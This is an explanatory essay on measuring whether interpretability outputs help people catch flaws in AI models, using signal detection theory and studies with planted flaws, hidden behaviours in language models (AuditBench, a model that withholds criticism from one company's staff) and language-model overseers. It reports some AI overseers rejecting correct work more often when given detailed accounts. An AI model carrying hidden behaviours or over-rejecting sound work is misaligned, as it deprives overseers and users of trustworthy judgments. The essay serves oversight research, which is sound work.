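# Measuring whether interpretability outputs help people detect flaws in AI models

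## What interpretability outputs are and what it means to detect a flaw

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how AI models arrive at their answers. Most current models are neural networks. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and training produces a very large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. Interpretability methods turn some of those numbers into interpretability outputs, which are things a person can look at, such as a heatmap over an image or a paragraph of text. One common reason for producing these outputs is oversight. An output should help the overseer, the person who has to judge whether a model or one of its answers is flawed, make better judgments. Testing whether it does requires an experiment with people.

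Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran an early experiment of this sort in *Why Should I Trust You?* to demonstrate LIME, their new explanation method. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Every wolf in the 20 training pictures stood in snow, and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

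The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

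LIME explains one prediction at a time. It divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, to those predictions by making this quantity small:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's predicted probability for an altered copy z, g(z) is the weighted sum's estimate of that probability from the patches still present, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of patches in the sum keeps the explanation short. The student sees the patches that contributed most to the prediction, with the rest of the picture greyed out. For the misclassified husky, those patches showed background snow.

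The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 before the explanations to 3 afterwards. Three independent readers judged whether each student's written reasons mentioned snow or the background. By majority vote, the number of students who mentioned either rose from 12 to 25.

The students may have detected a flaw, but this result can't establish that, because they all judged the same bad classifier and nobody judged a good one. The drop from 10 to 3 could have happened because students learned to read the explanations, or only because they became warier when asked a second time about an algorithm, now with odd grey pictures attached.

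### Hits and false alarms

Researchers can answer this question by testing the overseer on both models with planted flaws and sound models. A planted flaw is a defect that researchers build into a model on purpose, as with the snow, so that they know the right answer. A sound model is a comparison model that researchers have checked and found free of that defect. Each of the overseer's verdicts then falls into one of four categories.

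| | The overseer flags the model | The overseer lets the model pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is flawed** | Hit: a real flaw, caught | Miss: a real flaw, overlooked |
| **The model is sound** | False alarm: a good model, wrongly suspected | Correct rejection: a good model, rightly passed |

The hit rate is the share of flawed models that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models flagged. If "does not trust it" counts as a flag, the students' hit rate rose from 17 of 27 (63%) to 24 of 27 (89%). The bottom row of the table is empty because the students did not judge a sound classifier. A second group could have judged a wolf classifier trained on pictures with mixed backgrounds. If distrust of that classifier had stayed low, the explanations would have helped students tell good models from bad, but if it had also risen to 89%, they would only have made students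 more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures these two effects separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person tells flawed models from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before flagging a model.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem in a different way. Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations from two text classifiers side by side. Both sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had trained on raw newsgroup posts and relied on accidental cues such as words in the message headers. The other had trained on posts from which the researchers had removed many of those cues by hand. The raw version scored higher on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on fresh web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers were good at picking the cleaned version as the one that would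 do better in the real world. Blanket distrust cannot produce that result, since a person who distrusts both classifiers still has to choose one. However, the experiment doesn't show how well the same person would judge a single classifier without another to compare it to, as an overseer often has to do.

### What overseers get to look at

LIME's pictures are attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, after pasting a hospital's tag ("MGH") onto every X-ray from a child before puberty. The model came to rely on the tag, and a heatmap of its attributions highlighted the tag, as it should.

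The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for sound models. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With the plainest method on the hand X-rays, the flawed model's heatmaps scored 0.65 and the sound model's 0.56. On a dog-breed task with the same sort of tag, the sound model's heatmaps scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. An overseer who flags every model whose heatmaps highlight the tag would therefore flag both. Similarly, in the husky study, if a method also marks the snow when the classifier doesn't use it, students will write "snow" about a sound classifier too, even though it is fair to say that suspicion alone could never have made 25 students write it.

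The same study tested two other kinds of output, concept scores and ranked training examples. Concept scores measure how much a model's prediction depends on a concept that a person has named in advance. For the bone-age model, they appear as a bar chart with bars for clinical concepts and one for the hospital tag, which is included only because someone thought to test for it. Ranked training examples show which training images most influenced a particular prediction. Given a tagged X-ray, the flawed model's list contained a larger share of tagged training images than the sound model's.

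Feature visualizations show what one component inside the network responds to, rather than explaining an individual prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to 2014 work on AlexNet, an image classifier. That work showed that AlexNet's early layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. An overseer would hope to find a component that responds to something it shouldn't.

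Single components of a model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In large language models, it yields millions of features, and researchers now have other language models write the labels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives an example from a classifier for collapsed lungs. It shows each feature as a row of the five chest X-rays that activate it most, with an overlay marking where the feature is active. An AI agent scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a spurious cue, such as a medical device or the image border), though a radiologist could do this with the same images. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)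 gave human participants 30 minutes with a table of features from a news-article classifier. For each feature, the table listed how often it was active, how often the classifier erred when it was active, and the text that activated it most. One of their questions was which features went along with mistakes.

The newest kind of output is plain prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation, a list of numbers that the model computes between reading and writing, into a text description. They trained another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026),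 a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description included "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model had written the line. *Activation Oracles* (2025) similarly uses a model that answers people's questions about another model's activations. One test was to extract a secret word that the other model had learned to hint at but never state.

### Three different tasks

"Detecting a flaw" can mean at least three things: finding that a model is flawed, identifying the flaw, or catching a single wrong output. An overseer who succeeds at one may still fail at another.

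The husky results show that people can reach the correct verdict without the correct diagnosis, or the correct diagnosis without the correct verdict. Before seeing the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it without naming the real reason. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three still trusted the classifier. Only two students didn't mention snow, so at least one of the three who trusted the classifier did. A correct verdict may be enough to decide whether to release a model, but repairing the model requires the diagnosis.

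Detecting a flaw also requires deciding beforehand what counts as one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a data scientist who wants to "debug" an object detector. That goal is too vague to test, but researchers can test whether an output helps with her actual worry, which is that the model reports a tennis racket whenever it sees a person who might be holding one. Chen and colleagues compare this to medicine, where doctors use an X-ray to find a fracture and a heart monitor to find an irregular rhythm, though neither gives them a general understanding of the patient's health.

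Catching one wrong output is different again, because flawed models often give correct outputs and even sound models make some errors. The snow classifier got eight of its ten pictures right, so an overseer who correctly distrusted it would still have been wrong to overrule it on those eight.

### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Researchers usually ask first whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does. There are doubts about whether LIME's husky picture is faithful. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that replacing a patch of snow with its average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so a model's prediction may barely change even if it depends heavily on snow. This method may therefore measure the importance of snow poorly, although the 2016 classifier does have the flaw, since its makers put it there.

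Faithfulness is worth having, but it is not enough. The cleanest evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula, a linear regression. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients, which are a perfectly faithful explanation because they are the model. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

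The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price, and they measured how far people's estimates were from the formula's price. Among 1,250 participants, those who could see the formula's coefficients stayed closer to its price. A repeat with 750 new people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients also estimated the price less accurately than people who did not.

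The coefficients did help people understand the model. Those who saw a version with only two coefficients were better at predicting the formula's output, but they corrected its mistake less. The likely reason is information overload, as people busy with the coefficients seem to have overlooked the apartment's odd layout. In a later experiment, the researchers added a line of text pointing out the layout, and the difference between the groups nearly disappeared.

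Written readouts are easy to follow but sometimes false. In one case that Anthropic reports, a readout attributed a phrase about a white jacket to an input that did not contain it. An overseer can check that kind of error against the original text. A false statement about the model's internal reasoning reads just as smoothly but is much harder to check.

### Judging outputs by what people can do with them

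In response to results like these, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and on how much evidence there is that the action helps. They treat understandability and faithfulness as separate properties, and an explanation can have either without the other. For outputs that people use when deciding whether to rely on a model, they ask whether human decisions improve, which typically takes a study with human subjects to determine.

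One objection is that demanding action would discourage curiosity, since nobody can tell in advance which basic research will turn out useful. Orgad and colleagues largely accept that usefulness is hard to predict, and they propose tracking actionability across the field rather than requiring it of every paper. A more important problem for oversight is that a heatmap that leads overseers to reject every model they see has changed their decisions, and so would meet the bare definition of an action. Only the second grade, evidence that the action does good, rules it out. For flaw detection, that evidence has to include what overseers do with sound models.

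Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The figure is probably too low, since the search would miss evaluations described in other words. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. User studies appeared in 11% of them, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These percentages are rough, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample, but the gap between them is wide.

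Even 11% overstates how much is known about flaw detection, because many user studies measure something else. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that amounted to asking participants whether a method was explainable, yes or no. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 607 explainable AI papers that included user studies and found that most lacked basic safeguards, such as a comparison with a baseline or with a placebo explanation, which looks informative but contains no information about the model.

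## Separating the ability to detect from the readiness to raise an alarm

Signal detection theory dates from the 1950s, when engineers and mathematicians were studying how to pick out signals in noisy communication channels. Psychologists adopted it for experiments in which people say whether a faint light or sound was present, and researchers have since applied it to baggage screeners and to doctors who read medical images. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone looking down a street on a foggy night, who hears what may be footsteps, sees what may be the outline of a person, and has to decide whether anyone is there.

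The theory assumes that the observer combines all these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. Similarly, an overseer inspecting a model might notice that a heatmap highlights the edge of the picture, a feature label sounds odd, and one prediction looks wrong. Together, these clues leave a stronger or weaker impression that the model is flawed.

### Two distributions and a threshold

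The strength of the evidence varies among sound models and among flawed ones. Some sound models produce strange heatmaps, some flawed models produce clean ones, and an overseer's attention wanders. If we recorded the strength of the evidence for many sound models, the values would form a bell curve. The values for flawed models would form a second bell curve with a higher average. The two curves overlap, so evidence of moderate strength could come from either kind of model.

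The overseer therefore needs a threshold, and flags every model whose evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Catching more flawed models without flagging more sound ones requires moving the curves further apart.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The criterion (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold. At c = 0, the overseer is biased neither towards flagging nor against it. A positive c means the overseer wants strong evidence before flagging, and a negative c means weak evidence is enough.

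### From two rates to d′ and c

Nobody can observe the curves, but both measures can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The calculation uses a function, z(p), which gives the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area under a bell curve below it. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

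Put the centre of the sound curve at 0 and the threshold at t. The share of sound models above the threshold is F, which gives z(F) = −t. The centre of the flawed curve is at d′, so the share of flawed models above the threshold gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes t:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint between the curves is at d′/2, so the threshold's distance from it is t − d′/2. In terms of the two rates, that is:

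c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

These formulas work for any yes-or-no decision with a right answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models that must decide whether to act, where a hit is acting when the model should and a false alarm is acting when it shouldn't. Notation varies, though. Landy uses c for t, the threshold's distance from the centre of the sound curve, so values of c can be compared across studies only if the studies define c the same way.

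Rates near 0% or 100% are much harder to move than rates near 50%, and z accounts for this. Raising a hit rate from 50% to 60% takes a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, while raising it from 89% to 99% takes a shift of 1.1. Simply subtracting F from H, without using z, would treat the two improvements as equal.

### Two tools with the same hit rate

Suppose an overseer judges 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones. Without an interpretability tool, she flags 12 of the flawed models and 4 of the sound ones, so H = 0.60 and F = 0.20. The corresponding z values are 0.25 and −0.84. Her d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, and her c is −½(0.25 − 0.84) = +0.29. She then judges comparable sets of models with two different tools.

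| | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tool** | 12 of 20 (H = 0.60) | 4 of 20 (F = 0.20) | 70% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| **Tool A** | 16 of 20 (H = 0.80) | 8 of 20 (F = 0.40) | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| **Tool B** | 16 of 20 (H = 0.80) | 4 of 20 (F = 0.20) | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

Tool B made her better at telling flawed models from sound ones. Tool A raised her hit rate by 20 points without improving that ability. She could have got the same result without an interpretability method, by deciding to flag more models. Flagging more may be a good idea, since the best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

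The tools would have scored equally on a test with only flawed models, because she caught 16 with either one, up from 12 with no tool. Accuracy distinguishes tool A from tool B but doesn't show how tool A changed her judgments. She was right about 28 of the 40 models both with tool A and with no tool, but with tool A she missed half as many flawed models (4 instead of 8) and rejected twice as many sound ones (8 instead of 4).

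By the same arithmetic, the rise in distrust in the husky study, from 63% to 89%, is about 0.89 in units of z. If the explanations had also raised distrust of a sound classifier from, say, 20% to 52%, a change of threshold would account for the whole rise.

### Perfect scores

The formulas fail when an overseer flags every flawed model or no sound ones, because z is infinite at a rate of 0 or 1. With only 20 models of each kind, this will happen often. Landy describes two remedies. The common one adds half a verdict to each of the two cells in the affected row, so that 0 false alarms among 20 sound models become 0.5 among 21, or 2.4%. The other, which Hautus proposed in 1995 as less biased, adds half a verdict to all four cells for every overseer, even those with no rate of 0 or 1. Under that rule, the overseer without a tool has 12.5 hits out of 21 and 4.5 false alarms out of 21, and her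 d′ falls from 1.09 to 1.03.

The correction also sets a maximum d′ that depends on the length of the test. An overseer who makes no mistakes on 20 flawed and 20 sound models scores 3.96, while one who makes no mistakes on 10 of each scores only 3.38. Researchers therefore can't compare near-perfect scores from tests of different lengths. Any d′ based on a few dozen verdicts also has a wide margin of error. The better remedy is to choose flaws that people sometimes miss.

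### ROC curves from graded ratings

Yes-or-no verdicts show how the overseer does at one threshold. If she gives graded ratings instead, researchers can see how she would have done at several. Suppose the overseer without a tool had rated each of the 40 models on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Flawed models | Sound models | H and F if she flags this rating and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surely flawed** | 6 | 1 | H = 0.30, F = 0.05 |
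| **Probably flawed** | 6 | 3 | H = 0.60, F = 0.20 |
| **Probably sound** | 4 | 4 | H = 0.80, F = 0.40 |
| **Surely sound** | 4 | 12 | H = 1, F = 1 |

If only "surely flawed" counts as a flag, she catches 6 flawed models with 1 false alarm. Counting "probably flawed" as well gives her original verdicts. If "probably sound" also counts, she catches 16 with 8 false alarms, exactly her results with tool A, so her own ratings already contained the information that the tool seemed to provide.

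A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F at every threshold. Guessing produces points along the diagonal, where H equals F. The greater a person's ability, the more their curve bows towards the top-left corner, where they flag every flawed model and raise no false alarms. The overseer moves along her curve when her readiness to flag changes, and to a different curve when her ability changes. Her results with no tool and with tool A lie on the same curve, while her result with tool B lies above it.

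The area under the curve is the probability that she would pick the flawed model if she saw one flawed and one sound model side by side. With a d′ of 1.09 the area is 0.78, and with tool B's 1.68 it is 0.88. The area can be used to relate yes-or-no tests to side-by-side ones, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison of two text classifiers. The conversion isn't exact for real people because they often favour one position, such as the second of two items shown in turn.

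Graded ratings take little extra time to collect, and the same ratings can later help to measure overconfidence.

### When flawed models vary more than sound ones

So far we have assumed that both bell curves have the same width. For flaw detection this may well be wrong, because some flaws leave obvious signs and others leave almost none. Evidence from flawed models would then vary more than evidence from sound ones.

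Suppose that the flawed curve is twice as wide as the sound curve and that its centre is 1.5 units higher, where one unit is the standard deviation of the sound curve. An overseer with a threshold at 1 has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.25. If she lowers the threshold to 0, her rates become 77% and 50%, and d′ falls by 40% to 0.75, even though her ability to tell the models apart has not changed. Here, an interpretability output that only made people readier to flag models would appear to harm their ability, and one that only made them more cautious would appear to improve it.

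Researchers can use ratings to check whether the two curves have equal width. If they plot z(H) against z(F) at each threshold, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the flawed curve. The slope is 1 when the widths are equal, and 0.5 in this example. The four-point ratings in the table above give a slope close to 1. When the slope is clearly different from 1, researchers can fit it together with the distance between the curves, or report the area under the ROC curve, which they can calculate without assuming bell curves. A single yes-or-no verdict on each model gives only one point, which is not enough to estimate the slope.

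### The case for applying the theory to human oversight

Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, meaning oversight that reliably reduces risk. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that signal detection theory is a good framework for studying what helps or hinders them. Both sensitivity (the ability to detect errors) and the criterion (the readiness to raise an alarm) can depend on the task, the system and the person. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* illustrates the system's influence with two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Their performance depended on both what they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information.

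Measuring the ability to detect flaws separately from the readiness to raise an alarm matters because problems with each have different remedies. Overseers who can't tell good outputs from bad ones need better information or training, while those who can but flag too many or too few may only need different instructions.

Signal detection theory requires right answers to score people's judgments against. Langer, Baum and Schlicker want it to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and they accept that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Definitions of fairness conflict, so the same verdict could be a hit under one and a false alarm under another. Planted flaws avoid this problem, but a high d′ on them is not evidence of how well people judge cases where people disagree about what counts as a flaw.

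Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and expects them to remain aware of their own tendency to trust the outputs too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Researchers could instead run experiments to see whether overseers catch errors and which explanation method helps them most. Checklists cost much less than experiments, but an organisation can satisfy one without its oversight working. Experimental results may not carry over from one setting to another.

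One proposal is to use a checklist and run experiments where it leaves doubt. Tools A and B would both satisfy a checklist item about whether the overseer has an explanation tool, and only an experiment that included correct outputs would distinguish them.

### What happens to thresholds in studies with people

Some forms of help work like tool B. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course that taught analysts to tell AI-generated images from real ones. The training session showed them 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to answer "AI" more often. To guard against this, the researchers chose real images that also had flaws, such as compression marks, and checked the result using signal detection theory. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by 0.12 towards answering "AI", which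 could be due to chance.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a result closer to tool A. In the study, 290 people in Britain were given puzzles of 16 words each and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some puzzles included words that suggested a theme that wasn't there. Accepting a real theme counted as a hit, and accepting one that wasn't there counted as a false alarm. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The first of these received only the recommendation, the second also received an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and the third could also explore other interpretations. A fifth group received no recommendation and could only explore the evidence for and against, an approach called hypothesis-driven help. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten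 without.

The groups differed significantly in their thresholds (c) but not in overall accuracy or d′, so an evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed this difference. Compared with people who worked alone, c was lower by 0.19 among those who saw only a recommendation, by 0.21 among those who could also explore other interpretations, and by 0.34 among those who saw a recommendation with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold.

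Benk and Miller conclude that hypothesis-driven help keeps people's standards of evidence stable, but the data are less clear. The threshold for accepting a theme, c, fell by an estimated 0.09 in that group, with a standard error of 0.06, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 0.2, which is as large as the drop from a bare recommendation. People also took longer with hypothesis-driven help, averaging 48.5 seconds a puzzle compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. At baseline, c was 1.16, meaning people were very reluctant to accept a theme, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is good or bad depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

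*Beyond AI advice* (2026) fitted a signal detection model to several existing datasets in which people took advice from an AI, with and without explanations. The researchers found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected people's discrimination or their readiness to take good advice, so a new kind of interpretability output needs its own test.

### Longer accounts and more false alarms in five AI overseers

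The clearest demonstration of a moving threshold comes from a study in which the overseers were language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one model checks another's work and also sees an account of how carefully the first model did it. A common worry is that a thorough-sounding account will make the checker more likely to approve bad work, but it could also have the opposite effect, since each extra claim is one more thing to doubt.

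They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is affordable and has good food and good service. The overseer sees four restaurants, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation either meets every requirement or breaks exactly one, and when it breaks one, the excerpt that reveals the error is always on the screen. In the flawed version, the assistant recommends a restaurant that is too expensive, and one excerpt complains about an $80 meal for two.

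The researchers then varied two things while keeping the recommendation and the reviews the same. The account of the work was either absent, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through every requirement, or the same walk with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement. In flawed recommendations, that was the requirement the restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgements.

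When given accounts, the overseers rejected correct recommendations more often but did not miss more errors. Across all five overseers, the hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the longest one, and in 98% of the hits the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant had failed.

| AI overseer | False alarms without labels, from no account to the longest | False alarms with labels, from no account to the longest |
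|---|---|---|
| **qwen3-next-80b** | 58% to 96% | 25% to 65% |
| **minimax-m2.5** | 53% to 75% | 26% to 54% |
| **gemma-3-27b** | 37% to 58% | 5% to 30% |
| **Two Claude Opus models** | 22% to 30%, and 26% to 37% | No clear change |

The rises for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance, but those for the other three are not. Across all five overseers, each increase in the account's level of detail multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.44. In the unlabelled condition, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′, calculated from the overseers' pooled verdicts, rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that the accounts had made the overseers less able, and might look for a more capable model when they needed to adjust the threshold.

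If half of 1,000 recommendations were flawed, the overseers with no account would miss 7 flawed ones and reject 195 correct ones. With the detailed account, they would miss none and reject 300 correct ones. The detailed account is worth having only if missing a flawed recommendation is at least 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

Chen and colleagues sorted the reasons that the overseer models gave for all 934 false alarms, in which they rejected correct work. In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the overseer said it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. With labels, that reason disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. About half of the remaining false alarms came from overseers that treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, although the effect of the labels supports the main one. The most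 affected overseer was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (averaging 94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

The researchers attribute the change to the accounts' claims of checking rather than their length, partly because false alarms levelled off between the two longest versions. But the accounts that claimed more were also longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

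The conclusion that only the threshold moved has a more serious problem. The pooled d′ held steady, but the published figures for qwen3-next-80b, the most affected overseer, imply that its own d′ fell from about 2.2 with no account to about 0.6 with the longest one. This drop comes largely from perfect scores. Once an overseer catches every flaw, lowering the threshold can't raise its hit rate, so the formula counts the extra false alarms as lost ability. If its d′ had stayed the same, its true hit rate with the longest account would have been above 99.99%, and 57 judgements of flawed recommendations are too few to distinguish that from 98%. The overseers usually named the right requirement, which suggests that they could still see the errors. But for qwen3-next-80b, we can't tell from the hit and false-alarm rates alone whether it became more suspicious or less able to detect flaws.

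Testing harder flaws would settle this, and would also show whether a confident account can hide an error that isn't in plain view. People inspecting a neural network more often face errors of that kind, because no text on the screen states what is wrong. The accounts also described only the steps that a model claimed to have taken, and gave no information about its internal workings. And since Chen and colleagues tested no people on these tasks, we don't know whether human overseers would react the same way.

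## Building flawed and sound models with known answers

To calculate d′, researchers need both flawed and sound models, and they have to know which is which. They can seldom be sure whether a model somebody else trained is flawed, so they usually make their own. They choose a flaw, plant it in some models, and check that those models have it and the sound ones don't.

The checks matter because training doesn't always produce the intended flaw. A model trained with a hospital tag on every young child's X-ray might still have learned to judge age from the bones. If researchers count that model as flawed, they will record a miss when an overseer correctly passes it. If 4 of 20 models labeled as flawed were actually sound in this way, a perfect overseer would have a hit rate of only 80%.

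### Checking a flaw with the spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in image classifiers: the hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In each case, they added the signal to every training picture in one class.

They then calculated a "spurious score" for each model. This starts with pictures that lack the signal and that the model puts in some other class. The researchers add the signal to each picture and count how many the model now puts in the linked class. For a model f, a signal s and a linked class j, the score is:

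P( f(x + s) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is a picture without the signal and x + s is the same picture with the signal added. Suppose a model puts 160 untagged X-rays in classes other than "before puberty". The score is 0.90 if pasting the tag onto them moves 144 into "before puberty", and 0.05 if it moves only 8.

Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the three signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A model that scores 0.5 fits neither group, which is sensible because an overseer could defend either verdict on it. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points so that the results didn't depend on a single training run.

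The score is good evidence because the two versions of each picture differ only in the signal, so the signal must have caused any change in the prediction. But the score covers only the signals researchers thought to test. A model that passes all the checks might still rely on the type of X-ray scanner, as a real hip-fracture model did. If an overseer correctly flagged this flaw, the test would count it as a false alarm. Asking overseers why they flagged a model, and re-examining any model labelled sound that many of them flag, could reveal such mistakes.

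### Which flaw to plant

A heatmap can show a hospital tag clearly because the tag is a distinct object in one place, but a blurred background is much harder to show. With the simplest heatmap method on the hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal heatmap fell from 0.65 for the tag to 0.21 for the blur. A test that used only tags would make heatmaps look more useful than they are for flaws in general.

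Flaws also differ in whether they worsen the model's answers. A bone-age model that relies on the tag can answer correctly as long as the tag appears only on young children's X-rays. Its errors show up when a teenager's X-ray has a tag or a young child's doesn't. If a flaw is obvious from a model's ordinary answers, overseers don't need an interpretability output to find it, and the test can't show whether the output helps.

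Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained language models to have odd habits, then checked whether another language model could guess each habit from samples of the trained model's ordinary answers. The habit was too easy to guess in some models trained to bring up submarines, so the researchers left those models out of their main results. However, many real flaws do show in a model's answers, so a test that includes only flaws that are hard to guess this way covers only part of an overseer's job.

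Researchers also need to adjust how hard a flaw is to detect, because if everybody catches it, or nobody does, they can't measure whether an interpretability output helps. With language models, they can control how often a flaw appears and what triggers it. A model that flatters every user is easy to catch in conversation, but one that withholds criticism only from people who work at a particular company is much harder to catch. A small pilot without any interpretability output would show which flaws people sometimes miss.

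Real models often have several flaws, but planting one per model makes the results easier to interpret. If a model has two flaws and the overseer finds one, she correctly judges the model flawed, but she may have stopped looking before the interpretability output could help her find the other.

### Why sound models need oddities of their own

Planting a flaw usually changes a model in other ways. If the sound models are untouched originals, an overseer can score well by flagging anything that looks strange.

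This nearly happened with AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planned and found that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models trained by one method. The cause was an error in that method's training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

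This fault appeared in 66.3% of the worst-affected model's responses and in none of the original model's. An overseer comparing the two could have used the fault to pick out the flawed model, and so achieved a high d′, without learning anything about its hidden behaviour.

After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate fell to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were mistakes by the automatic checker. The three retrained models they examined kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions, but they still sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. Sheshadri and colleagues consider these side effects normal for this sort of training, so removing every telltale sign is probably unrealistic.

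A better solution is to give the sound models similar signs. For the bone-age task, researchers could paste the hospital tag onto randomly chosen X-rays of children of all ages. The model would see the tag in training but gain nothing by relying on it, and researchers could use the spurious score to confirm that it doesn't. For language models, researchers could use the same training method to plant a harmless habit, such as the preference for Italian food that Szablewski and colleagues planted. The overseer would then see something unusual in both models and have to judge whether it matters.

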